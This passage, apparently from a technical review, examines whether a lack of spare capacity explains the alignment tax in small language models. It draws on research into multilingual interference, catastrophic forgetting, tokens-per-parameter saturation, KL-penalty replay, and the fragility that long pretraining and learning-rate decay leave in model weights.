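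This may also help to explain why the 100-language model lagged behind. Including its vocabulary, it had about 1.8 times as many parameters as the 7-language model, close to the 1.9 times the formula gives. But the formula also gives 6.9 times as much training data. Both its vocabulary and too little training on each language could therefore have held the model back, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of model.

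### Less room or less practice

When a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, each language has a smaller share of the parameters and often gets less training. The model also gets more updates for other languages, which can interfere with what it has learned about each one. Few experiments separate these effects.

In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a tiny 1.49M-parameter network to turn online spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words, using between 1 and 12 language datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the text alone, the average score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of about 40%. The average leaves out Spanish and Italian, on which the network always scored below 0. When Rahbar held the total amount of training data fixed, the drop grew to about 52%.

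Rahbar concludes that the amount of data does not explain the decline, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate parameter share, exposure and interference. Holding total data fixed reduces exposure further, because each language then supplies only a fraction of the examples it would supply alone. Exposure also fell in the main experiment. Training lasted at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, enough for 58 passes through the English dataset alone but only 7 through all twelve datasets.

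Some of the conflict may have nothing to do with capacity. The network Rahbar describes reads one word at a time. It should change the English abbreviation "u" to "you" but leave the Dutch "u" unchanged, because that is already a correct word. Without some indication of the language, no amount of extra capacity will let the network get both right.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that sharing a network is harmful in itself. They trained over 10,000 small models of up to 45M parameters, covering 252 languages. They added text from ten other languages without removing any text in the target language. They also fixed how the target language was split into tokens, which rules out a poorer vocabulary as the cause.

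For languages with only 1 million tokens of text, adding text in other languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the target language. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages hurt the largest models as much as removing 63% of the target text, and the smallest as much as removing 88%. Larger models also gained more in the languages with little text. This fits the capacity hypothesis well, but Chang and colleagues always added ten languages, so they measured the effect of adding more text in other languages rather than adding more languages.

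Longpre and colleagues found milder interference in models of 2B parameters. They trained models on two languages in equal amounts and counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on a single language. If the languages neither helped nor harmed each other, the bilingual model would need twice as many tokens in total. The average pair needed about 12% more than that if the languages shared a writing system and 20% more if they did not, though most of these scores are estimates from a separate fine-tuning experiment. The pairs that interfered most in small models interfered less in larger ones.

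He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, propose instead that the loss on a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training data. If so, other languages would matter only because they take up training time. But Longpre and colleagues fitted their own formula to multilingual results using only the amount of text in the target language, and it explained 70% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the amount of text in other languages raised this to 98%, so exposure to the target language does not fully explain the results.

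### Where the curse disappears

The clearest evidence of how the harm depends on model size comes from machine translation. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) compared models that translated English into one language with models that translated it into several. In one comparison, Spanish had about 15 million sentence pairs, or 20% of the training data. Training on the other languages severely harmed Spanish translation in models of 11M and 44M parameters and had no harmful effect at 176M. At about 705M, it significantly improved Spanish translation.

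The number of languages had surprisingly little effect. With the amount of non-Spanish data held fixed, models performed about as well on Spanish when trained with fourteen other languages as with one. When there were few Spanish examples, spreading the other data over more languages helped slightly. With the full Spanish dataset, performance was also about the same whether the other language was French or Chinese.

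The size of the model relative to its data mattered much more. Adding other languages went from helping to hurting at the same proportion of other data for a 176M model with 15.2 million Spanish examples as for a 44M model with 3.8 million, as expected if capacity per example were the limit. However, training never lasted more than 100,000 steps, so adding other languages also meant fewer passes over the Spanish examples. Large models may have done better because they had more capacity or because they needed fewer passes.

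Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated these possibilities more directly in models of 1.1B and 3B parameters. They trained on 30 languages and varied the proportion of English. With total data fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss on the other languages rose once English made up more than about half, because English was replacing their text. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, the added English did not hurt performance on the others, even at 60% of the mixture.

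Foroutan and colleagues also trained 3B models on 25 to 400 languages besides English, always with 40 billion tokens of English. When languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages were given more weight, the loss on English rose slightly, from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. They attribute the remaining curse to finite capacity and low-quality text in rare languages rather than to the number of languages.

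Training on only a few languages may not cause the curse of multilinguality. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compares models trained on one, two, three and four languages, each with 515 billion tokens in total, and finds no significant drop in any language tested. Their task was unusually easy, though, because the texts in the other languages were translations of the English ones.

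### How much width languages need

A wide network can use superposition to pack many features into few dimensions, so a hundred languages don't need a hundred times as much space as one. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of dimensions only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of languages.

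Their construction represents a word in two parts. One part, $z_c$, is a vector of length 1 for the concept $c$, and all languages share it. The other, $u_\ell$, is a vector of length $r$ that identifies the language $\ell$. Placing the two side by side and rescaling gives

$$x_{c,\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,(z_c,\ u_\ell)$$

The similarity between two concepts $c$ and $c'$ in the same language is then

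$$\cos(x_{c,\ell},\, x_{c',\ell}) = \frac{\cos(z_c, z_{c'}) + r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

This formula is the same for every language, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in one language, it is in all of them. Only the language vectors take up extra space. They must be far enough apart to distinguish languages, but close enough together that translations of the same word stay closer than words with different meanings. The number of vectors that meet both conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

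The proof shows that a suitable arrangement exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes that all languages share the same concepts. It covers only the width a network needs, but the network also needs storage to learn which word goes with which concept in every language. Matching 50,000 words to 50,000 concepts takes about 0.8 million bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, 7,000 languages would take about 2.7 billion parameters, even though the language vectors need only 30 dimensions.

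Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer networks on up to 100 languages, in eight combinations of training budget, language proportions and choice of test languages. The quality of the representations declined in four of the combinations. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text, which agrees with the larger experiments that found exposure important.

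Evidence that real multilingual models suffer from crowding is weak. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested how well 24 English, Spanish and multilingual models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The multilingual models did worse. Their word vectors were more crowded, they split more words into pieces, and in Spanish their attention was less focused on the word that settles the meaning. Together, these three measures statistically accounted for the whole difference in performance. But crowding alone barely improved the prediction of performance, and more attention to the deciding word was associated with worse performance. Trott and Rivière note that these results are all correlational.

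### Alignment as one more language

The comparison supports the general idea behind the capacity hypothesis. Small networks of fixed size trade one objective off against another, even when neither loses any training data, and larger networks do this less. The translation results also include the change from harm to benefit that Bai and colleagues saw in RLHF. Explaining why size might help therefore requires no special assumption about human preferences.

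The comparison is much less informative about how large the effect should be. If alignment counted as one more language for a model that already had 50, the ATLAS formula would require only 0.5% more parameters to accommodate it. Even for a model with a single language, adding a second would require only 18% more parameters, along with the extra data. Both increases are far too small to explain why instruction tuning harmed an 8B model and helped a 68B one.

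The amounts of data also differ greatly. FLAN's tuning data came to about one ten-thousandth of the text its model was pretrained on. In the multilingual experiments, the harm came from data in other languages that was about as large as, or larger than, the data in the target language. Chang and colleagues found that adding 10 million tokens in other languages had almost no effect at any model size, even when the target language had only 1 million or 10 million tokens of its own. If alignment data behaved like text in another language, mixing such a small amount into pretraining should do almost no harm.

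Some causes of the curse have no counterpart in alignment. Safety training, for example, does not usually make existing words share their vocabulary with thousands of new ones. Languages are also easier to keep separate than alignment objectives, because a sentence's language is recognizable, while a reasonable request and a harmful one can look almost the same. Shaham and colleagues also gave their models a token that named the target language.

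The biggest difference is the order of training, since most multilingual models are trained on all their languages throughout. Foroutan and colleagues tested adding languages in stages. They trained 3B models on either English alone or English and three other major languages for the first quarter of training, then added the rest. Each time they added languages, loss on the earlier ones rose, then fell as training continued. By the end, the order had made little difference except where it changed how much text in a language the model was trained on.

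That recovery depended on keeping the earlier languages in the training mixture, and alignment training rarely keeps old data. When Longpre and colleagues continued training a multilingual model on one language alone, the loss on other languages sometimes rose immediately and sometimes fell before rising. Alignment training is therefore more like training a model on English first and then only on Spanish.

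## Small models that pretraining has already filled

Marek and colleagues trained small models on English first and then on Spanish. Whether a model could learn Spanish without losing English depended on how long it had been pretrained. This is the most direct test of spare capacity so far, because it varies how full a network is without changing its size.

### Tokens per parameter

Pretraining tokens per parameter is a common measure of how heavily a developer has trained a model. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best model size for a given training budget. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Among later estimates, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives 25.6 in one version of its analysis, and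 *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives 10 to 12.

These ratios are best if only the computation used in training matters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. For a model with many users, making it smaller and training it for longer therefore reduces total computation. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who expects a 13B model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7B model on enough extra text to match it would save 17% of the total computation.

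Developers of small models meant to be cheap to run train them on far more tokens per parameter. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* has 1.23B parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* describes a 350M model whose first version was trained on 10 trillion tokens and whose second was trained on 28 trillion, or about 29,000 and 80,000 per parameter. The two versions are the same size, but the second may have much less spare capacity.

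A saturated model, one with little spare capacity left, may still be learning. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150M-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end, although each further improvement took exponentially more text. A nearly full network might improve by replacing less useful details with more useful ones.

Tokens per parameter is also only a rough guide to how full a network is, because a model learns only part of what its training text contains.

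### One size, two lengths of pretraining

Marek and colleagues first trained a 6M-parameter network to convergence on English and Spanish together, in various proportions. No proportion gave a low loss on both languages. Because the network had converged, too little training on each language is an unlikely explanation.

They then compared two English models of this size. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 120 million in total, and the other on about 17,000 per parameter, or 100 billion in total. They fine-tuned both on Spanish and added a penalty for changing what the model had learned before:

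$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Spanish}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this one averages over samples from $\pi_0$, so it grows if $\pi$ gives a low probability to English that $\pi_0$ would generate.

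The method needs no stored pretraining data, because the frozen copy generates the English. It starts from a marker that identifies the dataset and samples one token after another. At each position, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Ordinary next-token training on the same samples gives the same gradient on average, but a noisier one, because each position has only one sampled token as its target.

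With this penalty, the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. In the model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, performance in one language fell as performance in the other rose, and $\lambda$ determined how much.

The penalty is essential to this result. Without it, a network can lose English even if it has room for both languages, just as the earlier two-parameter network lost a skill it had room to keep.

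Marek and colleagues trained a 2M-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do each earlier task. Replaying examples that the model had generated itself prevented all forgetting, so the network must have had room for all four tasks.

A model that still loses English under a strong penalty had a training signal to retain it. The model may lack the capacity for both languages, or training may have failed to find a solution that exists. The experiment that trained networks on both languages from the start makes a lack of capacity more likely, because those networks faced a similar trade-off without having to preserve any earlier learning.

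To fill in the range between the two models, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6M models for various lengths of time and fine-tuned each with penalties of various strengths. Fine-tuning stopped when a model reached a target loss on Spanish or had gone through the Spanish data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting but kept the most heavily pretrained models from reaching the target. For a given size, models pretrained for longer forgot more.

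The heavily trained models may have forgotten more English because they knew more at the start. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter still has poor English. Greater forgetting therefore does not mean that the heavily trained models ended up with worse English than the lightly trained ones.

### Different sizes, equal loss

Marek and colleagues addressed this objection in their second design. They pretrained models of different sizes until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish as before. The larger models forgot less. If equal loss means that the models had learned about the same amount, the larger ones had more spare capacity.

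However, a small model needs far more text to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining loss shows how much more:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The table shows how much text each model size would need to match a 1B model trained on 20 billion tokens, based on their fitted values ($E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $\beta = 0.28$).

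| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 billion | 6 |
| 1B | 20 billion | 20 |
| 500M | 40 billion | 80 |
| 250M | 122 billion | 490 |
| 125M | 1.2 trillion | 9,300 |

The last rows are probably too low, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ones. Marek and colleagues' models were much smaller than these, but the same problem applies. At equal loss, the smaller model has also been pretrained for much longer relative to its size, which may have made its weights more fragile as well as filling them.

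The fixed-size experiment shows that the length of pretraining matters even when size does not change. Neither design tests whether size still matters when every model is pretrained on the same number of tokens per parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models, from 41M to 1.27B parameters, on about 100 tokens per parameter each. When they fine-tuned these models on various kinds of text, the smaller ones still forgot more.

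This result is consistent with the saturation explanation. If pretraining leaves the same fraction of every network free, the 1.27B model has 31 times as much free space as the 41M model for the same fine-tuning data. Neither study compares large and small models with the same total free space.

### Replay matters more than size

Marek and colleagues also compared the effect of size with that of replay. They pretrained models of various sizes on various amounts of educational web text, then fine-tuned them on mathematical text to a fixed loss. They measured forgetting as the percentage of pretraining wasted, so a model that has lost 10% has the loss it would have had after training on 10% fewer tokens. Without replay, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial loss. Replay, in the form of a KL penalty on pretraining text, eliminated most forgetting at every size and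 had a much larger effect than size did. With the penalty, larger models still forgot slightly less.

Bethune and colleagues' results allow a rough exchange rate between replay and size. They mixed a fraction $p$ of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and found that the rise in pretraining loss followed

$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. They fitted the constants separately for 12 kinds of text. Since $p$ and $N$ appear only in the product $(1+Bp)N$, replay reduces forgetting by as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger. For scientific papers from arXiv, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay is worth a model 6.4 times as large. Over all 12 kinds of text, it is worth between 3.6 times (legal texts) and 92 times (mathematics problems), with a median of about 8. The small remainder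 $E$, about 0.05 nats, does not shrink with either.

Bethune and colleagues interpret $B$ as a measure of how efficiently the model uses the parameters it devotes to the old data. They also suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between tasks, while large ones can learn a new task and keep most of the old knowledge. But replay adds no parameters, so if one old example in every hundred prevents most of the damage, the network already had enough capacity to avoid most of it.

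Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205M model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text after it had trained on 30 billion tokens, or about 146 per parameter. Ordinary fine-tuning harmed its general language performance, but the KL penalty nearly eliminated that harm. The penalty worked as well with text the model had generated itself as with real pretraining text. This model, too, evidently had enough room for the new task, even after seven times the compute-optimal amount of training.

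LoRA, by contrast, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. But removing a LoRA adapter restores the old model exactly, so the knowledge was still in the network and the adapter had only changed how the network used it.

### Forgetting without a shortage of room

The learning rate also affects forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6M models at different learning rates until their loss on English reached 3.2 nats, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. A high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning gave the least forgetting, with or without replay. The fine-tuning rate affects forgetting even when the model size, the pretrained model and the final Spanish loss are all the same, so the amount a model forgets is a poor measure of how much spare capacity it had.

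Lowering the fine-tuning rate stops helping below a certain point, where halving it again only doubles the number of steps. Replay avoids most of these extra steps, since it let Marek and colleagues train quickly at a high rate without much forgetting.

Switching languages may cause damage that has little to do with capacity. *A Deafening Silence* traces much of the forgetting after training on Korean to the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. Each training step slightly pushes down tokens that never appear in the Korean text. These pushes point in a consistent direction, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales them up to full-sized updates. In five settings, freezing the output-embedding values with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Spanish shares more tokens with English than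 Korean does, so the effect was probably smaller in Marek and colleagues' models. Replay would also counteract it by bringing back the English tokens.

Some lost performance can return without replay. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. During the collapse, fine-tuning moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new kind of answer. This hid the facts but left the differences between them mostly intact, and subtracting the shared movement eliminated the collapse. The slow decline came from changes to the representations of individual facts, which erased those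 facts.

Fine-tuning only on Spanish could cause a similar shared shift, since all the new answers are Spanish words. A penalty would discourage such a shift, which is another reason to give more weight to the runs with a penalty than to those without one.

### A practical 1B model

Marek and colleagues ran one experiment on a model that people actually use, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that accuracy, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop.

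Marek and colleagues generated the replay text by giving the model only the token that marks the start of a document. Although the model had been instruction-tuned, it produced text resembling pretraining data, including a medical article and Python code. Text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that next-token training forced the model to learn another body of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

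This model was trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter, so it might have been expected to behave more like the saturated 6M model. Its size is one likely reason for the difference. At 2 bits per parameter, 1% of its capacity is about 25 million bits, twice the entire capacity of the 6M model. Learning Verilog may also take less capacity than learning Spanish, and three knowledge tests could miss forgetting that would show up in the loss on ordinary text. Meta also made this model by pruning a larger one and training it on larger models' predictions, so its token count is not strictly comparable with the others.

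### From Spanish to human preferences

These experiments support a limited form of the capacity hypothesis, in which a lack of spare capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting that no replay can remove. The evidence for that minimum comes from very small networks, most with at most 46M parameters. Marek and colleagues also used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for spare capacity rather than measuring stored information directly.

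The new task was also a whole language or a large technical subject, which contains far more information than preference labels. Marek and colleagues did not test preference training, and a model without the capacity to learn Spanish might still be able to learn to refuse dangerous requests.

Saturation could account for part of the tax in the smallest models that Bai and colleagues trained. Their 13M model probably trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 per parameter, which is a higher ratio than the saturated English model had. But the boundary between a tax and a bonus was at roughly 10B parameters, where 400 billion tokens come to only 40 per parameter. Any model above about 2.7B parameters would have had fewer tokens per parameter than the 205M model that learned mathematics with almost no forgetting. So saturation probably doesn't explain a tax just below the boundary.

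The lack of a training signal to retain earlier abilities is a more plausible cause there. Bai and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty and applied it to the model's answers in conversation, not to general text. But their largest models improved under the same weak penalty, so the missing signal cannot by itself explain why the effect depends on size.

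## Long pretraining and fragile weights

Long pretraining may leave a small model with little spare capacity. It may also make the model's weights fragile, so that a change of the same size does more damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested fragility by adding random noise to pretrained models. The noise did the most damage to the models with the longest pretraining, even though it gave them nothing to learn.

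### More pretraining, worse results after tuning

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining and released. The checkpoints had been pretrained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that Bai and colleagues had collected. The models learned to imitate the answers that people preferred, so this was instruction tuning rather than RLHF. For each checkpoint, the researchers tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the model that followed instructions best.

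Before tuning, benchmark scores rose steadily with more pretraining. After tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, its scores on these tests fell to the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens.

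For the model trained on images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on questions about images, but its score on PIQA, a test of physical commonsense, fell.

The decline did not appear in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This does not show that size protects a model, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 tokens per parameter for that model. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, which a 7B model would reach at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

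Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B comparison also has a flaw. All the checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove the difference in learning rate, they pretrained their own models.

### Damage from random noise

These models had 15M, 30M and 90M parameters, not counting embeddings. Springer and colleagues trained each size on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, with a separate run for each amount, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The 30M model received about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, depending on the run.

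They then added noise to the finished weights $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights' random initial values. This scales the noise to each layer but keeps it the same for every length of pretraining. The measure of damage is perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on web text.

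For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the length of pretraining, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Perplexity after the noise followed a U-shaped curve. It fell at first because extra pretraining improved the model by more than it increased the damage, then rose once the damage grew faster than the model improved. The turning point came earlier with more noise.

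### The same curve after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions rather than at random, so Springer and colleagues tested it separately. They fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including ones for mathematics, code and text classification. The distance the weights moved was about proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining, so holding the learning rate fixed kept that distance roughly constant.

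At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised web-text perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. When the rate was high enough, perplexity after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. On some datasets, performance on the new task also eventually got worse with longer pretraining.

In practice, a developer would choose a suitable learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues did this, longer pretraining still eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets they highlight, including mathematics and code. Lower learning rates could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

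### A linear model of fragility

Springer and colleagues explain the U-shaped curve with a simple network that multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices. Its task consists of $d$ independent features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \dots > \sigma_d$. Gradient descent learns these features roughly one at a time, strongest first. If both matrices then receive independent noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in every entry, the expected error after learning $n$ features is

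$$\sum_{i>n} \sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2 \sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i \;+\; d^3\gamma^4$$

The first term is the error from features the network has not learned. The second is the damage to features it has learned, and the third stays constant during training. Learning feature $n$ therefore changes the error by $(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$, which reduces the error only if $\sigma_n > 2d\gamma^2$.

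Suppose there are four features with strengths 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.25, and $2d\gamma^2 = 1$. The table leaves out the constant term.

| Features learned | Error without noise | Damage from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.31 | 0 | 20.31 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 4 | 8.31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 6 | 6.31 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 6.5 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The last two features cause more damage than the error they remove. Without noise, the network's error reaches zero, so it has room for all four features. The U-shaped curve therefore does not require a shortage of capacity.

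The theory of fine-tuning is similar. The new task uses the same features at different strengths, and any feature that pretraining has not yet learned stays at zero, as in Feng and colleagues' linear network. Fine-tuning moves a learned feature from its old strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ to a new one $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$, which adds $(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the error on the pretraining task. Learning the feature had removed $(\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ from that error. In this idealized case, having learned the feature therefore leaves the pretraining error higher only if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength. The theory shows how fragility can arise, but it doesn't show that ordinary post-training meets this demanding condition.

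### Fragile or full?

Noise contains nothing for the network to store, so a lack of room for new material cannot explain the damage. But saturation could cause the fragility in another way. A network that stores more bits per parameter may need more precise parameter values, in which case noise would destroy more of the stored information. Separating the two explanations requires models that have learned about the same amount but differ in fragility.

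Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, produced such models by changing how they pretrained them. Near the end of pretraining, the increase in loss from a small weight change $\Delta$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Forgetting thus depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss rises along the way. A model with high curvature, or sharpness, is fragile.

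They used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low after a small harmful change. In one comparison, they pretrained 60M-parameter models with and without it on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, then fine-tuned both on code until they reached the same loss on it. Pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by 0.1 in the sharpness-aware one. Among checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, the sharpness-aware models also forgot less. If equal loss means that the models had learned about the same amount, saturation cannot explain the difference.

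Sharpness-aware training also helped a larger model. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using either the standard method or the sharpness-aware one. The sharpness-aware version forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35% less after instruction tuning, but it did no better after training on music data. Both versions were the same size, so at least some of the forgetting could be avoided without adding capacity.

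Curvature is only a rough guide to the damage from larger changes to the weights. Springer and colleagues found that the actual loss rose well above the curvature-based estimate, while Watts and colleagues, using different models and fine-tuning tasks, found that it usually stayed below. Fragility also doesn't make forgetting inevitable, because replay can steer training away from the directions that harm old skills, whereas random noise moves the weights in every direction.

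### The role of learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, which is called learning-rate decay. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, makes models fragile. They measured how much random noise changed the predictions of checkpoints from SmolLM3, a 3B model, and Apertus, an 8B model. Both models' developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the decay began and then rose sharply.

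Forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped in SmolLM3 when the learning rate began to decay. The model was pretrained on about 11 trillion tokens, or 3,700 per parameter, so a very long period at a constant learning rate had done little to make it fragile. But Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that the decay causes fragility.

Controlled experiments on quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, support their argument. Rounding, like adding noise, changes the weights without training the network on anything new. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained a 160M-parameter model at a constant learning rate and began decaying the rate at different points, for total runs of about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did similar damage after every decay, despite the tenfold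 difference in data. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the number of tokens.

Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate gradually in their controlled experiments. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs spent more steps at low rates. Some of the effect they attribute to longer pretraining may therefore come from longer decay. Longer pretraining may still matter on its own, since damage from rounding also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant.

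*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tested models pretrained without learning rate decay. The table compares their average benchmark scores with the best score from any model trained with decay.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

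The models trained without decay performed worse before tuning but better after it. In the 1B model, decay made the loss two to three times as sharp. The differences after tuning are small. Because the benchmarks before and after tuning were not the same, the table shows which model was better at each stage, but not how much each one forgot.

If decay is a major cause of fragility, fragility is a weaker explanation for small models' higher alignment tax. Developers use decay in models of every size, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that damage from rounding rose sharply during the final decay in OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B parameters. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, the 8B model benefited more from skipping decay than the 1B model did.

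### Replications and reinforcement learning

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, found the same decline in OLMo-1B with Anthropic-HH and a second instruction dataset. They reduced it by starting with the pretraining objective and gradually switching to the new one. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can also make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics, but that it made small vision models more stable. Progressive sensitivity may therefore not be universal, although Springer and colleagues conjecture that it is.

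*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of comparing checkpoints from a single run by giving every model its own complete learning-rate decay. Its 1B models trained on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens of general text, then on mathematics, before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Results improved little beyond 80 billion tokens, and some scores outside mathematics fell after 160 billion. For example, accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 31.6% to 29.9% when scored on the most common of 16 answers to each question. The drop is small, but it came at a far lower ratio of tokens to parameters than in OLMo-1B. Because the models had gone through instruction tuning first, reinforcement learning may not have caused the drop.

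Other studies of reinforcement learning found no such decline. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds diminishing returns from longer pretraining in models from 20M to 680M parameters. In *OctoThinker* (2025), results after reinforcement learning kept improving as an extra stage of training on mathematical text grew from 20 billion to 100 billion tokens.

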